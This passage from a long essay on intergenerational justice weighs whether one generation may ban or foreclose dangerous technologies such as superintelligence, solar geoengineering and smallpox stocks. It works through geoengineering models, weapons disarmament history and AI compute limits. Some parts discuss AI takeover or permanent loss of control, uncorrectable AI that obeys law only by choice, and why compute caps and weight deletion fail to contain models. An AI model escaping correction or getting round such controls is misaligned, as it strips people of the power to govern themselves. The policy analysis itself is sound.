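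The reply is weaker when there are few decision-makers. Suppose that only one international project could build superintelligence in 2060, and that it had excellent staff and strict oversight. People who prevented it in the 2020s could not justify doing so by citing the most careless of fifty laboratories. They would have to believe either that nobody could make this decision safely, which is not disrespectful to anyone in particular, or that the project's directors would have worse judgment than their own, which is the belief Shiffrin objects to.

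Even then, denying access might be justified despite the insult. Cornell treats paternalism as a reason against a policy, but one that stronger reasons can outweigh. An official in 2050 who resents the distrust has a real complaint, but a much smaller one than that of the people who would die of the virus.

### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

Mill thought that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should have no legal force. As Sládeček explains, Mill objected that such a contract reduces the person's ability to make voluntary choices later. Some technologies could do the same to a whole generation. If voters gave a machine permanent control of the world in 2060, they could not reverse that decision in 2064.

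In one respect, the argument is stronger for a generation than for a person. Refusing to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery restricts him partly for his own sake, which is awkward for an opponent of paternalism like Mill. But a generation that gives up control would also give it up for everyone born later, so preventing that would protect third parties. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a person's right to take reckless risks on the ground that his life "belongs to him and to no one else", but the voters of 2060 could not claim that the future of humanity belongs only to them.

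The argument carries over less well in other respects. Mill only wanted the law to refuse to enforce the contract. The man could keep obeying his master as long as he liked and leave when he changed his mind. No court could release people from a machine that nobody can switch off, so anyone who wanted to protect later choices would have to prevent it from being built. This would be a much greater restriction than Mill had in mind, and it would apply before anyone had made the choice that he thought should not be binding.

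A contract of slavery is also certain to end a person's freedom, whereas the vote in 2060 creates only a 5% risk. Mill would let a well-informed man risk crossing the unsafe bridge, even though death would end his later choices as completely as slavery would. So for willing voters, Mill's argument against slavery contracts applies to deliberately handing over control, but hardly to accepting a small chance of losing it. The case for stopping the 2060 project therefore has to rest mainly on the people who did not agree to it.

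Governments could also stretch the argument too far. Sládeček reports Quong's worry that a state allowed to protect people's capacity for choice could also restrict fatty food or mountaineering, since both can damage the body or mind. A generation could likewise claim that any technology it disliked would weaken its successors' ability to choose. The comparison with slavery is convincing only when the loss would be nearly total and permanent. Pods would meet that standard if entering one destroyed the ability to leave, but not if users could leave whenever they wished.

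### People who owe their existence to a ban

A lasting ban changes who is later born, which makes it harder to say whom the ban harms or helps. Unruh (2024), in *On Axel Gosseries's What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, explains this non-identity problem with an example from Derek Parfit. A community chooses between two energy policies that are both safe for two centuries. The riskier one gives people a somewhat higher standard of living during that time, but then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. The victims would never have existed under the safer policy. On the standard account, an act harms someone only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The riskier policy would then have harmed none of its victims, provided that their lives were worth living.

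Ordinary policies can change who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that more than a million babies may have been born because of Erasmus, the European student exchange programme.

A man born in 2100 who falls ill with a disease that superintelligence might have cured could complain that the people who banned the technology in 2030 had no right to decide for him. But if the ban had failed, his parents would probably never have been born, and neither would he. As long as his life is worth living, he can't say that the ban made him worse off.

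He could still object that the founders of the ban distrusted his judgement, since on Shiffrin's account that can be wrong even if it leaves him no worse off. He also has an ordinary complaint against the politicians who keep the ban in force in 2140, because lifting it then might cure him and would not affect whether he was born. The non-identity problem therefore weakens his complaint against the founders more than his complaint against the people who maintain the ban. If the founders had made the technology impossible to recover, nobody would be maintaining a ban for him to blame. He would then have less to complain about under the harshest form of foreclosure than under a ban that parliament could repeal. That seems perverse, which is a reason to doubt the standard account of harm.

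The same reasoning undermines the founders' claim to have protected him. Unruh points out that the non-identity problem applies to benefits as well as harms. If the ban did not make anyone born in 2100 worse off, it did not make any of them better off either, because without it different people would have been born. Defenders of foreclosure who use the problem to dismiss complaints about lost cures must also apply it to their claims about lives saved.

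One solution is to count people as harmed whenever their well-being falls below some absolute level, whatever would have happened otherwise. A woman who dies of an engineered virus at 30 is below any plausible threshold, while a man who lives comfortably to 85 without a futuristic cure is probably above it. On this account, denying access can still largely be defended as protection, and complaints about lost benefits become weaker. Those complaints don't disappear, though, because the account can also recognise unfairness in how benefits are distributed, Unruh argues. People in 2100 could object, for example, if the generation of 2030 had used the technology to lengthen its own lives and then destroyed it.

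Gosseries prefers to separate justice from harm entirely. On his view, a generation can treat later people unjustly by leaving them less than their fair share, even if it harms none of them. Those who want to ban a technology and those who want to keep it can then both appeal to justice, and they have to argue about how to weigh safety against opportunity. Unruh replies that harm still matters morally. She compares a policy whose dangers would strike within a century with one whose dangers would come later. Both may be unjust, but on the standard account only the first harms anyone, which might seem to justify giving less weight to people in the distant future. If so, the claim that denying access protects people would be strongest for those already alive.

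Others answer the problem by appealing to rights that people will have whoever they turn out to be, such as the right not to be killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intergenerational justice explains that future people will have rights once they exist, and that present acts can violate those rights by setting back their future interests. But the entry denies that anyone has a right to be born, so extinction would not violate the rights of the people it prevented from existing.

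If the 2060 vote led to a machine that killed everyone, the people wronged would be among the ten billion then alive, especially the children and the dissenters. The loss of all later generations would count against the project only on an *impersonal* view, which holds that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for any particular person. If the machine instead left people alive but permanently powerless, everyone born under it could complain about the voters' decision. People who block a technology can therefore more easily claim to protect the unborn if they are preventing a permanent loss of control than if they are preventing extinction, though most people would think extinction worse.

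## Whether successors will judge better or worse than we do

When only a few people would decide how to use a technology, anyone who denies it to them has to predict how well they would judge. Researchers have debated this prediction most explicitly for *solar geoengineering*, which would offset global warming by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The most widely discussed method is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody yet has a system that could do this on the necessary scale, and the present generation can choose whether to fund the research that would give its successors the option.

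### Arming the future

The Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen revived interest in geoengineering in 2006. He thought cutting emissions was by far the best policy, but he had little hope that governments would do it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, calls the reasoning behind such proposals the *arm the future* argument. According to this argument, if governments keep failing to cut emissions, people some decades from now may have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, which would be bad but less bad than the catastrophe. They can choose geoengineering only if scientists have already done the research, so the research should start soon.

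Gardiner thinks this argument is much weaker than it looks. One of his objections is that the research could help cause the emergency, because governments that expect a technical fix may cut emissions less. Another is that the emergency has not happened yet, so there is still time to prevent it or prepare for it. A passer-by who sees a child drowning should not stop to ask how she got into the pond, but people who foresee such an accident can build a wall around the pond. People who foresee a climate emergency could likewise pay for a crash programme to make clean energy cheap, or set up a reserve of solar panels and a scheme for climate refugees.

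Gardiner also objects that the people who offer to arm the future are the ones endangering it. People who endanger others through their own fault owe them more than a risky way out. The present generation might owe its successors a large compensation fund, or might even have to try risky geoengineering on itself. Gardiner worries that rich countries will welcome any argument that lets them go on emitting, a vulnerability he calls *moral corruption*. He adds that being forced to choose a lesser evil may permanently mar people's lives, even if they choose correctly.

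Most of these objections show that research would not be enough, not that it would be wrong. A generation that owes its successors a compensation fund may also owe them the research. The objections to the research itself are that it may weaken efforts to cut emissions and may be hard to stop. Gardiner observes that "big projects that are started tend to get done", partly because people want to justify what they have already spent.

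Betz and Cacean's *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering* (2012) reconstructs the argument for having geoengineering ready. The argument begins with a possible future in which nobody has reliable probabilities and the worst result of using the technology is clearly less bad than the worst result of doing without it. In that situation, people should choose the option whose worst result is least bad. If the situation may arise, the technology should be ready, unless there are weightier moral reasons against having it ready. Critics of the starting premise reply that geoengineering might worsen the disasters it was meant to relieve, so it might not be the lesser evil.

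Even if the technology ought to be ready, Betz and Cacean point out that developing it now is justified only if the side effects of the research are negligible compared with the benefit of being ready, and if there is no better way to get ready in time. They list possible side effects raised in the debate, including new lobby groups that oppose emission cuts, a project that nobody can halt, and a country that uses the technology alone.

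Successors' judgement matters in their reconstruction because the premises about an emergency cover when it would be right to use the technology, but not whether successors would use it only then. Someone can accept that geoengineering would be the lesser evil in a catastrophe and still oppose research into it, because they expect later governments to use it when there is no catastrophe.

### A model with two generations

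The economists Goeschl, Heyen and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *The Intergenerational Transfer of Solar Radiation Management Capabilities and Atmospheric Carbon Stocks*, built a model of this worry. It has four steps:

1. The present generation decides whether to pay a fixed amount *K* for research that is certain to produce a working technology.
2. It chooses what share *A* of the expected rise in atmospheric carbon to prevent, at a cost of *A*².
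3. Nature reveals how sensitive the climate is to carbon. With probability *p* the sensitivity λ is high, and otherwise it is low.
4. The future generation, if it has the technology, decides how much of the rise, *D*, to offset by cooling.

The remaining warming does damage of λ²(1 − *A* − *D*)². Cooling also has side effects, such as changes in rainfall, which cost ρ*D*. The future generation may care less about these than the present one does, so it ignores a share β of them. It therefore chooses *D* to minimise

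λ²(1 − *A* − *D*)² + (1 − β)ρ*D*.

The solution is

*D* = 1 − *A* − (1 − β)ρ / (2λ²),

or zero if this is negative. Successors therefore cool the planet more if the climate is sensitive, if they inherit a lot of carbon, or if they ignore more of the side effects.

The present generation cares about its successors' costs as much as its own but counts the side effects in full. It minimises *K* + *A*² plus the average of λ²(1 − *A* − *D*)² + ρ*D*, given how its successors will choose *D*. It should supply the technology if doing so reduces the other costs by more than *K*. This reduction shrinks as β grows. The present generation should therefore withhold the technology if the research is too expensive or if successors would ignore too much of the harm.

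### How much bias it takes

In an example from Goeschl and colleagues, *p* is 0.1, ρ is 1.15, and λ is 2 in a sensitive climate and 1 in a mild one. The same carbon then does four times as much damage in the sensitive climate. Preventing the whole rise in carbon would cost one unit.

Without the technology, the average of λ² is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, so the present generation minimises *A*² + 1.3(1 − *A*)². It does best to prevent about 56.5% of the rise, at a total cost of about 0.565. If it supplies the technology to successors who count all the side effects, it does best to prevent about 50% of the rise, and the total cost falls to 0.524, excluding the research. The research is worth doing if it costs less than 0.041.

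All of this saving comes from letting successors decide after they have learned how sensitive the climate is. If the present generation had to fix the amount of cooling in advance, it would choose none, because each unit would do 1.15 of harm and prevent only about 1.13 of expected damage. Successors' extra knowledge is therefore worth 0.041 in this example, and their bias reduces that value.

| Share of side effects that successors ignore (β) | Best emission cut if the technology is supplied | Total cost before research | Saving compared with withholding |
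|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% | 0.524 | 0.041 |
| 0.2 | 54.0% | 0.527 | 0.038 |
| 0.3 | 57.5% | 0.541 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 57.5% | 0.590 | −0.025 |
| 1 | 57.5% | 0.819 | −0.254 |

For β above about 0.26, the total cost before research is about 0.514 + 0.306β². This equals 0.565 when β is about 0.41. If successors would ignore more than 41% of the side effects, the present generation does better to withhold the technology even if the research is free. (The paper's printed formula for this boundary seems to lack a factor of ρ², and would put the figure at about 0.47.)

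Most of the loss comes from what successors do in a mild climate, which is nine times as likely as a sensitive one. If they ignore half the side effects, they offset about 14% of the original rise in a mild climate, although the present generation would want them to offset none. A small bias does little damage because successors with such a bias still use the technology only if the climate is sensitive.

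The present generation can also restrain its successors more mildly, by leaving them less carbon. In the example, it prevents 57.5% of the rise if its successors are strongly biased, slightly more than it would if they had no geoengineering technology. Goeschl and colleagues regard this as a new result, since people usually expect geoengineering research to weaken emission cuts. However, deeper cuts become too expensive before they remove every temptation to use the technology.

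### Mistakes, different values and harm to others

Goeschl and colleagues suggest that successors might ignore side effects because they panic in an emergency, listen to lobbyists or have different preferences. The model represents all of these reasons with one parameter, β, but they don't give the present generation the same right to interfere.

Successors might be mistaken, for example by expecting sulphate particles to disturb their rainfall half as much as they really would. Withholding the technology to save them from hurting themselves would then be paternalism, and good evidence about rainfall might protect them just as well. Or they might know exactly how the rainfall will change but mind it less than we would, perhaps because they grew up with air conditioning and irrigated farms. Withholding the technology would then override their values, which is harder to defend.

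The side effects might instead fall on others. A rich country might cool itself and cause a drought in a poor one. Gardiner and McKinnon also warn of "generationally parochial geoengineering", in which a generation acts on its own narrow concerns and neglects people born later. The particles soon fall out of the sky while the carbon dioxide stays, so if people stopped spraying, the warming they had masked would return quickly. A generation that used the technology heavily could therefore leave the next one with little choice but to continue. Withholding the technology is protective only when the harm falls on others, including harm that successors cause by mistake.

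Even then, withholding may hurt the people it is meant to protect. The political scientist Joshua Horton and the physicist David Keith have argued that rich countries could help the global poor by cooling the planet, even if they did it for their own benefit. If that is right, both the research and the lack of it endanger third parties such as poor farmers.

Successors may also count less harm because there is less harm than the present generation estimates. The model measures every loss by the present generation's estimate of the side effects, so it treats any disagreement as the successors' bias. *Are there reasons against open-ended research into solar radiation management?* (Quaas, Quaas and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the side effects as uncertain, so research may show how harmful they are.

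In the first model, suppose that successors would count only half the side effects that the present generation expects, and that the present generation prevents 57.5% of the rise in carbon. Supplying the technology then raises the total cost by 0.025 if the present generation is right about the side effects, but lowers it by 0.067 if the successors are right. When the research is free, the present generation should therefore supply the technology unless it is at least 73% confident in its own estimate.

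That result holds only if the worst case is mild. If misusing a technology could kill everyone, a 27% chance that successors were right would be far too low.

### More knowledge and worse pressures

Successors will usually know more than we do. They will have seen, for example, how the climate responded to decades of emissions, and they will probably have better models and instruments. They will also live with more of the consequences than people who decide for them in advance. These are strong reasons to trust a health agency in 2050 to decide whether it needs smallpox virus for a drug trial.

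But future generations may have to decide under worse conditions. During a heatwave that was killing thousands of people a day, a government might use whatever would cool the country fastest. The American Meteorological Society warned in 2009 that geoengineering technologies, once developed, might enable "short-sighted and unwise deployment decisions". By then, there might also be an industry with an interest in using these technologies. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* reports that several start-ups already claim to be developing the technology.

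Rivalry is a third pressure. The philosopher Britta Clark, in *How to Argue About Solar Geoengineering*, cites estimates that spraying particles would cost between 2 and 10 billion dollars a year, compared with trillions for switching the world to renewable energy. Many governments could afford it alone, and one might start first because it feared a neighbour's plans. The more governments are able to act alone, the more likely it is that one will start too soon, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

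Extra knowledge reduces mistakes, but does much less to counter the temptation to shift harm to others or the pressure to act before rivals do. A government that knows exactly where its actions will cause a drought may still go ahead if the victims live abroad. A better forecast might even help it keep the benefits and send the harm elsewhere. The case for distrusting successors is therefore strongest when they face these pressures, and weakest when they have time and would suffer from their own mistakes.

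Successors who better understood whether people can control superintelligence would be less likely to wrongly lift a ban on uncontrolled AI, but they would be more likely to do so if they believed a rival was months away from building superintelligence. Nobody can say which influence would be stronger, or whether the chance of a mistaken lifting would stay below 21%, the point at which a permanent ban became the better choice in the earlier example.

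People often predict that their successors will judge well or badly depending on which prediction supports their preferred policy. Clark accuses both sides in the geoengineering debate of doing this. Some supporters of research think governments are too selfish to cut emissions, but expect the same governments to use geoengineering responsibly and keep cutting emissions afterwards. Some opponents do the reverse. In 2022, more than 60 scientists and academics signed a letter calling the world order unfit to control geoengineering fairly, although they thought it could still decarbonise the economy.

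Clark proposes that both sides should assume powerful people will keep pursuing what they see as their own interests. Anyone who departs from that assumption for one technology has to explain why. Under that assumption, the choice is between too few emission cuts without the technology and probably even fewer with it, but with some chance of relieving the damage. She doesn't claim that this settles whether to do the research.

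The same demand for consistency is awkward for both sides in the debate over bans. Someone who thinks later governments will be too reckless to hold a technology has to explain why they would obey a treaty against it, and will be drawn to destroying materials instead. Someone who trusts later governments to decide wisely when to lift a ban can't also assume that they would misuse the technology as soon as they had it, and so should be content with an ordinary law.

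The present generation can take measures between supplying a finished technology and forbidding all research. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon argues that research could lock later generations into using geoengineering, but that rules could detect, slow or stop this. She thinks nobody can defend the research as a precaution without such rules. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* (2021) adds that in practice nobody can ensure the technology will never be used. If so, refusing to study it may leave successors just as tempted to use it but with less knowledge of its side effects.

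### Descendants who differ from us

The economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable, suspects that much of this distrust has little to do with danger. In his 2023 Quillette essay "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?", he argued that fear of AI is largely fear of descendants who differ from us. He considers advanced AI systems a kind of descendant because people will make them and they will inherit much of human culture. Even without AI, he argues, later humans would have values that people today would find strange.

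His comparison with the past is a good one. A devout farmer in 1500 would probably have been appalled by modern attitudes to religion, marriage and authority, but hardly anyone now thinks the farmer would have been entitled to prevent them. People today who would withhold a technology merely to keep the future familiar are in the same position.

One can test how much of a particular fear is an objection to the future's values. Suppose that AI systems gradually took over most decisions, that nobody lost their life, property or freedom as a result, and that people in 2150 were glad it had happened. Someone who would still want to prevent this mainly objects to the future's values, and Hanson is right that such a person has a weak claim to decide for everyone else.

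Most supporters of a ban on superintelligence instead fear that it would kill people or take away their power to govern themselves. They can fear this without objecting to the AI's values, since humans with familiar values have often killed one another. The victims would be third parties even if the AI's values closely resembled their own.

In "Prefer Law to Values", a 2009 blog post, Robin Hanson argued that people should care more about whether future robots obey the law than about whether they share human values. Property law already protects the savings of retired people, even though they are weaker than the young and often disagree with them. This is reassuring if AI systems need the same laws to deal with one another and humans can still enforce them. It is much less reassuring about AI that nobody can correct, which will obey the law only as long as it chooses to.

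The comparison with descendants also depends on whether AI systems would have experiences. If they had none, a world of only AI systems would have no one to enjoy the new values.

### Whether the present is better placed

A generation that distrusts its successors should also examine its own record. Goeschl and colleagues assume in their model that the present generation weighs its successors' costs equally with its own and cuts emissions accordingly. But Gardiner points out that global emissions rose by almost 30% between 1990 and 2005, after the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had established the danger. He thinks each generation is tempted to pass the costs of its emissions on to later people, who cannot object.

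Suppose in the example the present generation prevents only 20% of the rise in carbon, whatever it decides about research. Without the technology, the total cost is then 0.872. With it, the cost before research is about 0.654 + 0.306β², so supplying the technology is better unless successors would ignore more than 84% of the side effects. When the present generation neglects its duties, its successors need the technology more, and their bias has to be much worse to justify denying it.

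The result is different if the research itself causes the present generation to neglect those duties. If that generation would have prevented 56.5% of the rise without the technology but prevents only 20% with it, supplying the technology raises the harm from 0.565 to at least 0.654, even if successors judge perfectly. Gardiner's worry about moral corruption, which concerns people alive now, is therefore at least as important as the faults of the successors he describes.

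The AI industry offers more recent evidence about present judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others.

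One interpretation is that commercial pressure overrode the company's judgement, and it dropped its promise once keeping it looked expensive. Another is that the company judged correctly that a pause by one developer would achieve little if its rivals carried on. Amodei's call for coordination fits the second interpretation, although a company also has a commercial reason to want its rivals to slow down. Refusing to stop alone is compatible with wanting everyone to stop together.

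On either interpretation, the present generation already faces the rivalry that people expect to distort their successors' judgement, so it can't claim to judge more calmly than they will. One company's policy is also weak evidence of how voters or governments would judge.

The present generation does have the advantage of coming first. Gardiner notes that the best time to stop a project may be before people have spent money on it and created institutions to promote it. Scientists deciding now not to make mirror bacteria face no industry built around them, so they may decide more freely than their successors could once one existed. Solar geoengineering is still at an early enough stage to offer a similar advantage. For advanced AI, much of that advantage is gone because large companies already depend on building more capable systems.

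## Whether access can be closed off and later reopened

A ban on a catastrophic technology protects people only while it keeps the technology out of reach, and later generations can revise the ban only if they can recover the technology. Governments have decades of experience closing off access to weapons and viruses but have hardly ever reopened it on purpose, so there is less evidence about reopening.

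### Forgetting how to make a bomb

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995) that nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented, contrary to the common view. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, including designers and computing specialists, and found that textbooks and computer programs gave a designer only part of what the job required. Simulations only approximate an explosion, so designers had to judge when to trust them. They learned this over years of working beside experienced colleagues and seeing nuclear tests confirm or refute their predictions. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designing and testing stopped for long enough, the skill would die with the people who had it, and later generations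 would have to reinvent the bomb rather than look up how to build it.

Early nuclear weapons programs provide some evidence for this. The Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Soviet scientists had a description of that bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but did not explode a copy until August 1949. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. A lack of skill explains only part of these delays, since both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium.

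In a 1997 essay for the London Review of Books, MacKenzie added the case of Iraq, which spent about a decade on a nuclear programme with up to 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Western companies were willing to sell it equipment, but progress was slow, partly because the staff could not learn to use the equipment quickly enough. MacKenzie also doubted that a government could cheat on disarmament by hiding finished weapons. Sophisticated warheads depend on tritium, a radioactive gas that decays by half in just over twelve years, so a warhead left unattended for twenty years would not work properly. He concluded only that, after a couple of generations without production, rebuilding would be "significantly harder than conventional wisdom allows".

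The United States has since accidentally lost a piece of this knowledge and then recovered it. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the nuclear weapons agency had lost the knowledge needed to make a material code-named Fogbank, which it needed to refurbish an old warhead. The agency had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost everyone who understood the process had retired or left. Solving the problem cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year. So a skill can disappear within about twenty years, as MacKenzie and Spinardi feared, but a rich state with working laboratories can get it back fairly quickly.

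Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has doubted the idea that nuclear weapons could be uninvented and proposed a "transactional" view of their designers' tacit knowledge. If people develop this skill by working with materials, instruments and one another, and it is not a fixed stock that shrinks as they retire, a later team with similar equipment could develop its own. That team would not need to match the old designers' skill, because a crude bomb can destroy a city and is much easier to make than a missile warhead.

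### Disarmament as a matter of degree

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It dismantled six around 1990 and has not rebuilt them. No country with a large arsenal has done the same, so claims about how long such a country would stay disarmed are partly guesswork.

In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) places disarmament on a scale of how costly and difficult it would be to rearm, rather than asking whether a country can give up nuclear weapons permanently. At the low end, a government dismantles its warheads but keeps the components, factories and staff. Further along, it gives up the means of production, and it could go further still by giving up nuclear power. Ritchie accepts that there is "no process through which irreversibility can be guaranteed", because a state that put rearmament above everything else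 could probably manage it.

He also borrows a distinction from research on how technologies disappear. In *weak decline*, people stop making or using a technology, but the factories, skills and organisations survive, so restarting is fairly easy. In *strong decline*, those are lost too. The United States drifted towards strong decline in the 1990s, although it meant to keep its nuclear arsenal. After the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, the armed services offered fewer nuclear careers, and experienced staff left the laboratories. Critics called this "structural disarmament", and the government eventually took concerted action to reverse it.

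A ban on nuclear weapons would therefore be easier to reverse in the first years after production stops, while experienced designers can still train new ones. Later, a government would have to pay for trial and error of the kind Fogbank required, but on thousands of components at once.

Ritchie gives as much weight to whether a society wants nuclear weapons as to whether it can build them. A society might come to see nuclear weapons as it now sees slavery, and choose not to build them even though it had the physicists and reactors to do so. This would suit people who want future generations to remain free to choose, because it removes none of their options. But stigma protects people only if it takes hold in every country that could build a bomb.

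Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, argued against irreversible disarmament in 2024. One difficulty with this goal is that a country unable to rearm would be helpless if a rival had hidden some weapons or could rebuild faster. Keeping the ability to rearm would offer some protection, but it would also look like a threat to other countries, and a crisis could start a race to rebuild. If MacKenzie is right about tritium, hidden warheads are less of a worry than secret reconstruction. Inspectors would then do more good by watching reactors and enrichment plants than by trying to erase knowledge of physics.

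### Declared stockpiles and secret programmes

Governments have a good record of destroying the chemical weapons they admit to having. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stock in July 2023. By then eight countries had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents while international inspectors checked the work.

The record on undeclared weapons is much worse. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the convention's inspection body held the Syrian government responsible. The government had either kept some sarin or made more. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. Less than six months later,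 someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to launch the treaty and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

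Lack of skill may have held back other would-be users more than the treaty did. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that tacit knowledge and good organisation are among the hardest things for a weapons programme to acquire. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. It used sarin, a chemical weapon, to kill more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The skill barrier may be weakening as instruments improve and expert advice becomes easier to get, so it could be much lower by 2050.

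The treaties have mainly closed off access for governments that wanted this. Neither convention takes away a country's chemical or pharmaceutical industry, so a government that withdrew lawfully or cheated would already have most of the people and equipment it needed to make the banned weapons.

### The last smallpox stocks

Smallpox virus has stayed out of reach more completely than any of these weapons. Dozens of laboratories held it in the 1970s. In 1978 it escaped from one in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer. By 1984 only the American and Soviet repositories still held it, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has caught the disease since the Birmingham outbreak.

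WHO's advisers wanted both repositories to destroy their smallpox stocks by the end of 1993. Member states moved the date to 1995, 1999 and then 2002, when they agreed to keep the virus for further research without a fixed deadline. They discussed it again in 2011 and 2014 and still set no date. Each postponement was supposed to be temporary, but together they have lasted more than thirty years. The option stays open by default because the stocks remain until governments agree on a date to destroy them.

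Meanwhile, destroying virus stocks has become less final. In 2016 WHO's advisers learned that a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans had made horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA. The team published its work in 2018 and presented it as a step towards a safer vaccine. Critics replied that the work also made recreating smallpox look more feasible to people who might want to.

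The synthesis of horsepox strengthened Inger Damon's argument for continuing research on live smallpox virus. It also strengthened the case for destroying the remaining stocks, because future generations would lose less if scientists could recreate the virus when they needed it. The decision about the stocks therefore matters less than it did in 1993. Destroying them would still prevent an accident or theft at the two repositories, but preventing others from making the virus now depends more on controlling who can order DNA and for what.

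It would also depend on knowing where all the virus is. In July 2014, staff clearing out a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. Two still contained live virus.

### Stopping before anyone starts

Nobody has made mirror bacteria, so there is no stock to hide or industry to dismantle. Some of the 38 scientists who published the warning about them in *Science* in December 2024 had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take a large investment. Funders and governments therefore had time to prevent it without having to track down people already making one.

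Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss what to do, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Deciding where to stop has been harder, because some research that would make mirror-image drugs easier to produce would also bring scientists closer to creating a living mirror cell. If they stop just before the finished bacterium, later generations would lose almost nothing, but a reckless laboratory would need only one more step to make it. Stopping much earlier would protect people for longer but would mean giving up some useful medicine.

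If later evidence showed that mirror bacteria would be safe, later generations could reopen access by funding the research. They would have lost time but no existing skills. Early restraint is therefore unusually easy to reverse lawfully. It is also hard to break quickly, because anyone who broke it would face the same decade of work. But this restraint is less than two years old and hardly anyone has much to gain by breaking it, so it is weak evidence about technologies that companies and armies badly want.

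### A limit that loosens by itself

Many proposals for halting AI would limit *training compute*, the number of operations a developer may use to train a model, but a fixed limit loosens as methods improve. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a limit of *L* operations permits what would originally have taken

*L* × *g*^*t*

operations. If efficiency triples every year, that is 3^5, or 243, times as much after five years, even if every developer obeys the law.

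Nobody knows the true rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of roughly two to six a year, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of three to sixty. The table shows what these rates would mean for a limit set at a thousandth of the compute a dangerous system would need with today's methods.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the limit permits after five years, relative to the start | Years until it permits the dangerous system |
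|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 32 times | 10.0 |
| 3 times | 243 times | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 3.9 |
| 60 times | About 780 million times | 1.7 |

The estimates differ so much partly because small differences in the data have large effects. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

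*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. To find *k*, they compared larger and smaller models that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed capability then falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But *k* rested on only three families of models. One of them implied a yearly factor of about four and another about twenty, and the full range ran from 1, which means no progress at all, to 50.

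A ban might also slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that two innovations account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as training runs get larger. If so, developers who had to stay below a limit would gain less from new methods than past figures suggest. They would also discover fewer new methods, because researchers need compute for their experiments, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. But Barnett warns that restricting human researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

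Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls, more actors become able to break an agreement. Developers might also split one large training run among many small clusters, each within the limit. So a compute limit mainly delays access, and the length of the delay is uncertain by a factor of about six in the table.

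### Copies that nobody can recall

Limits on training are much more useful before a dangerous model exists than afterwards. According to Barnett, a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and deleting the original leaves those copies in place. A later government could criminalize using the copies, but it would have to find every one to enforce the law completely.

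Even if a dangerous model's weights have stayed secret, a government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival, because nobody knows how to verify that none remain. Training normally spreads copies across many chips, and developers save more copies during training.

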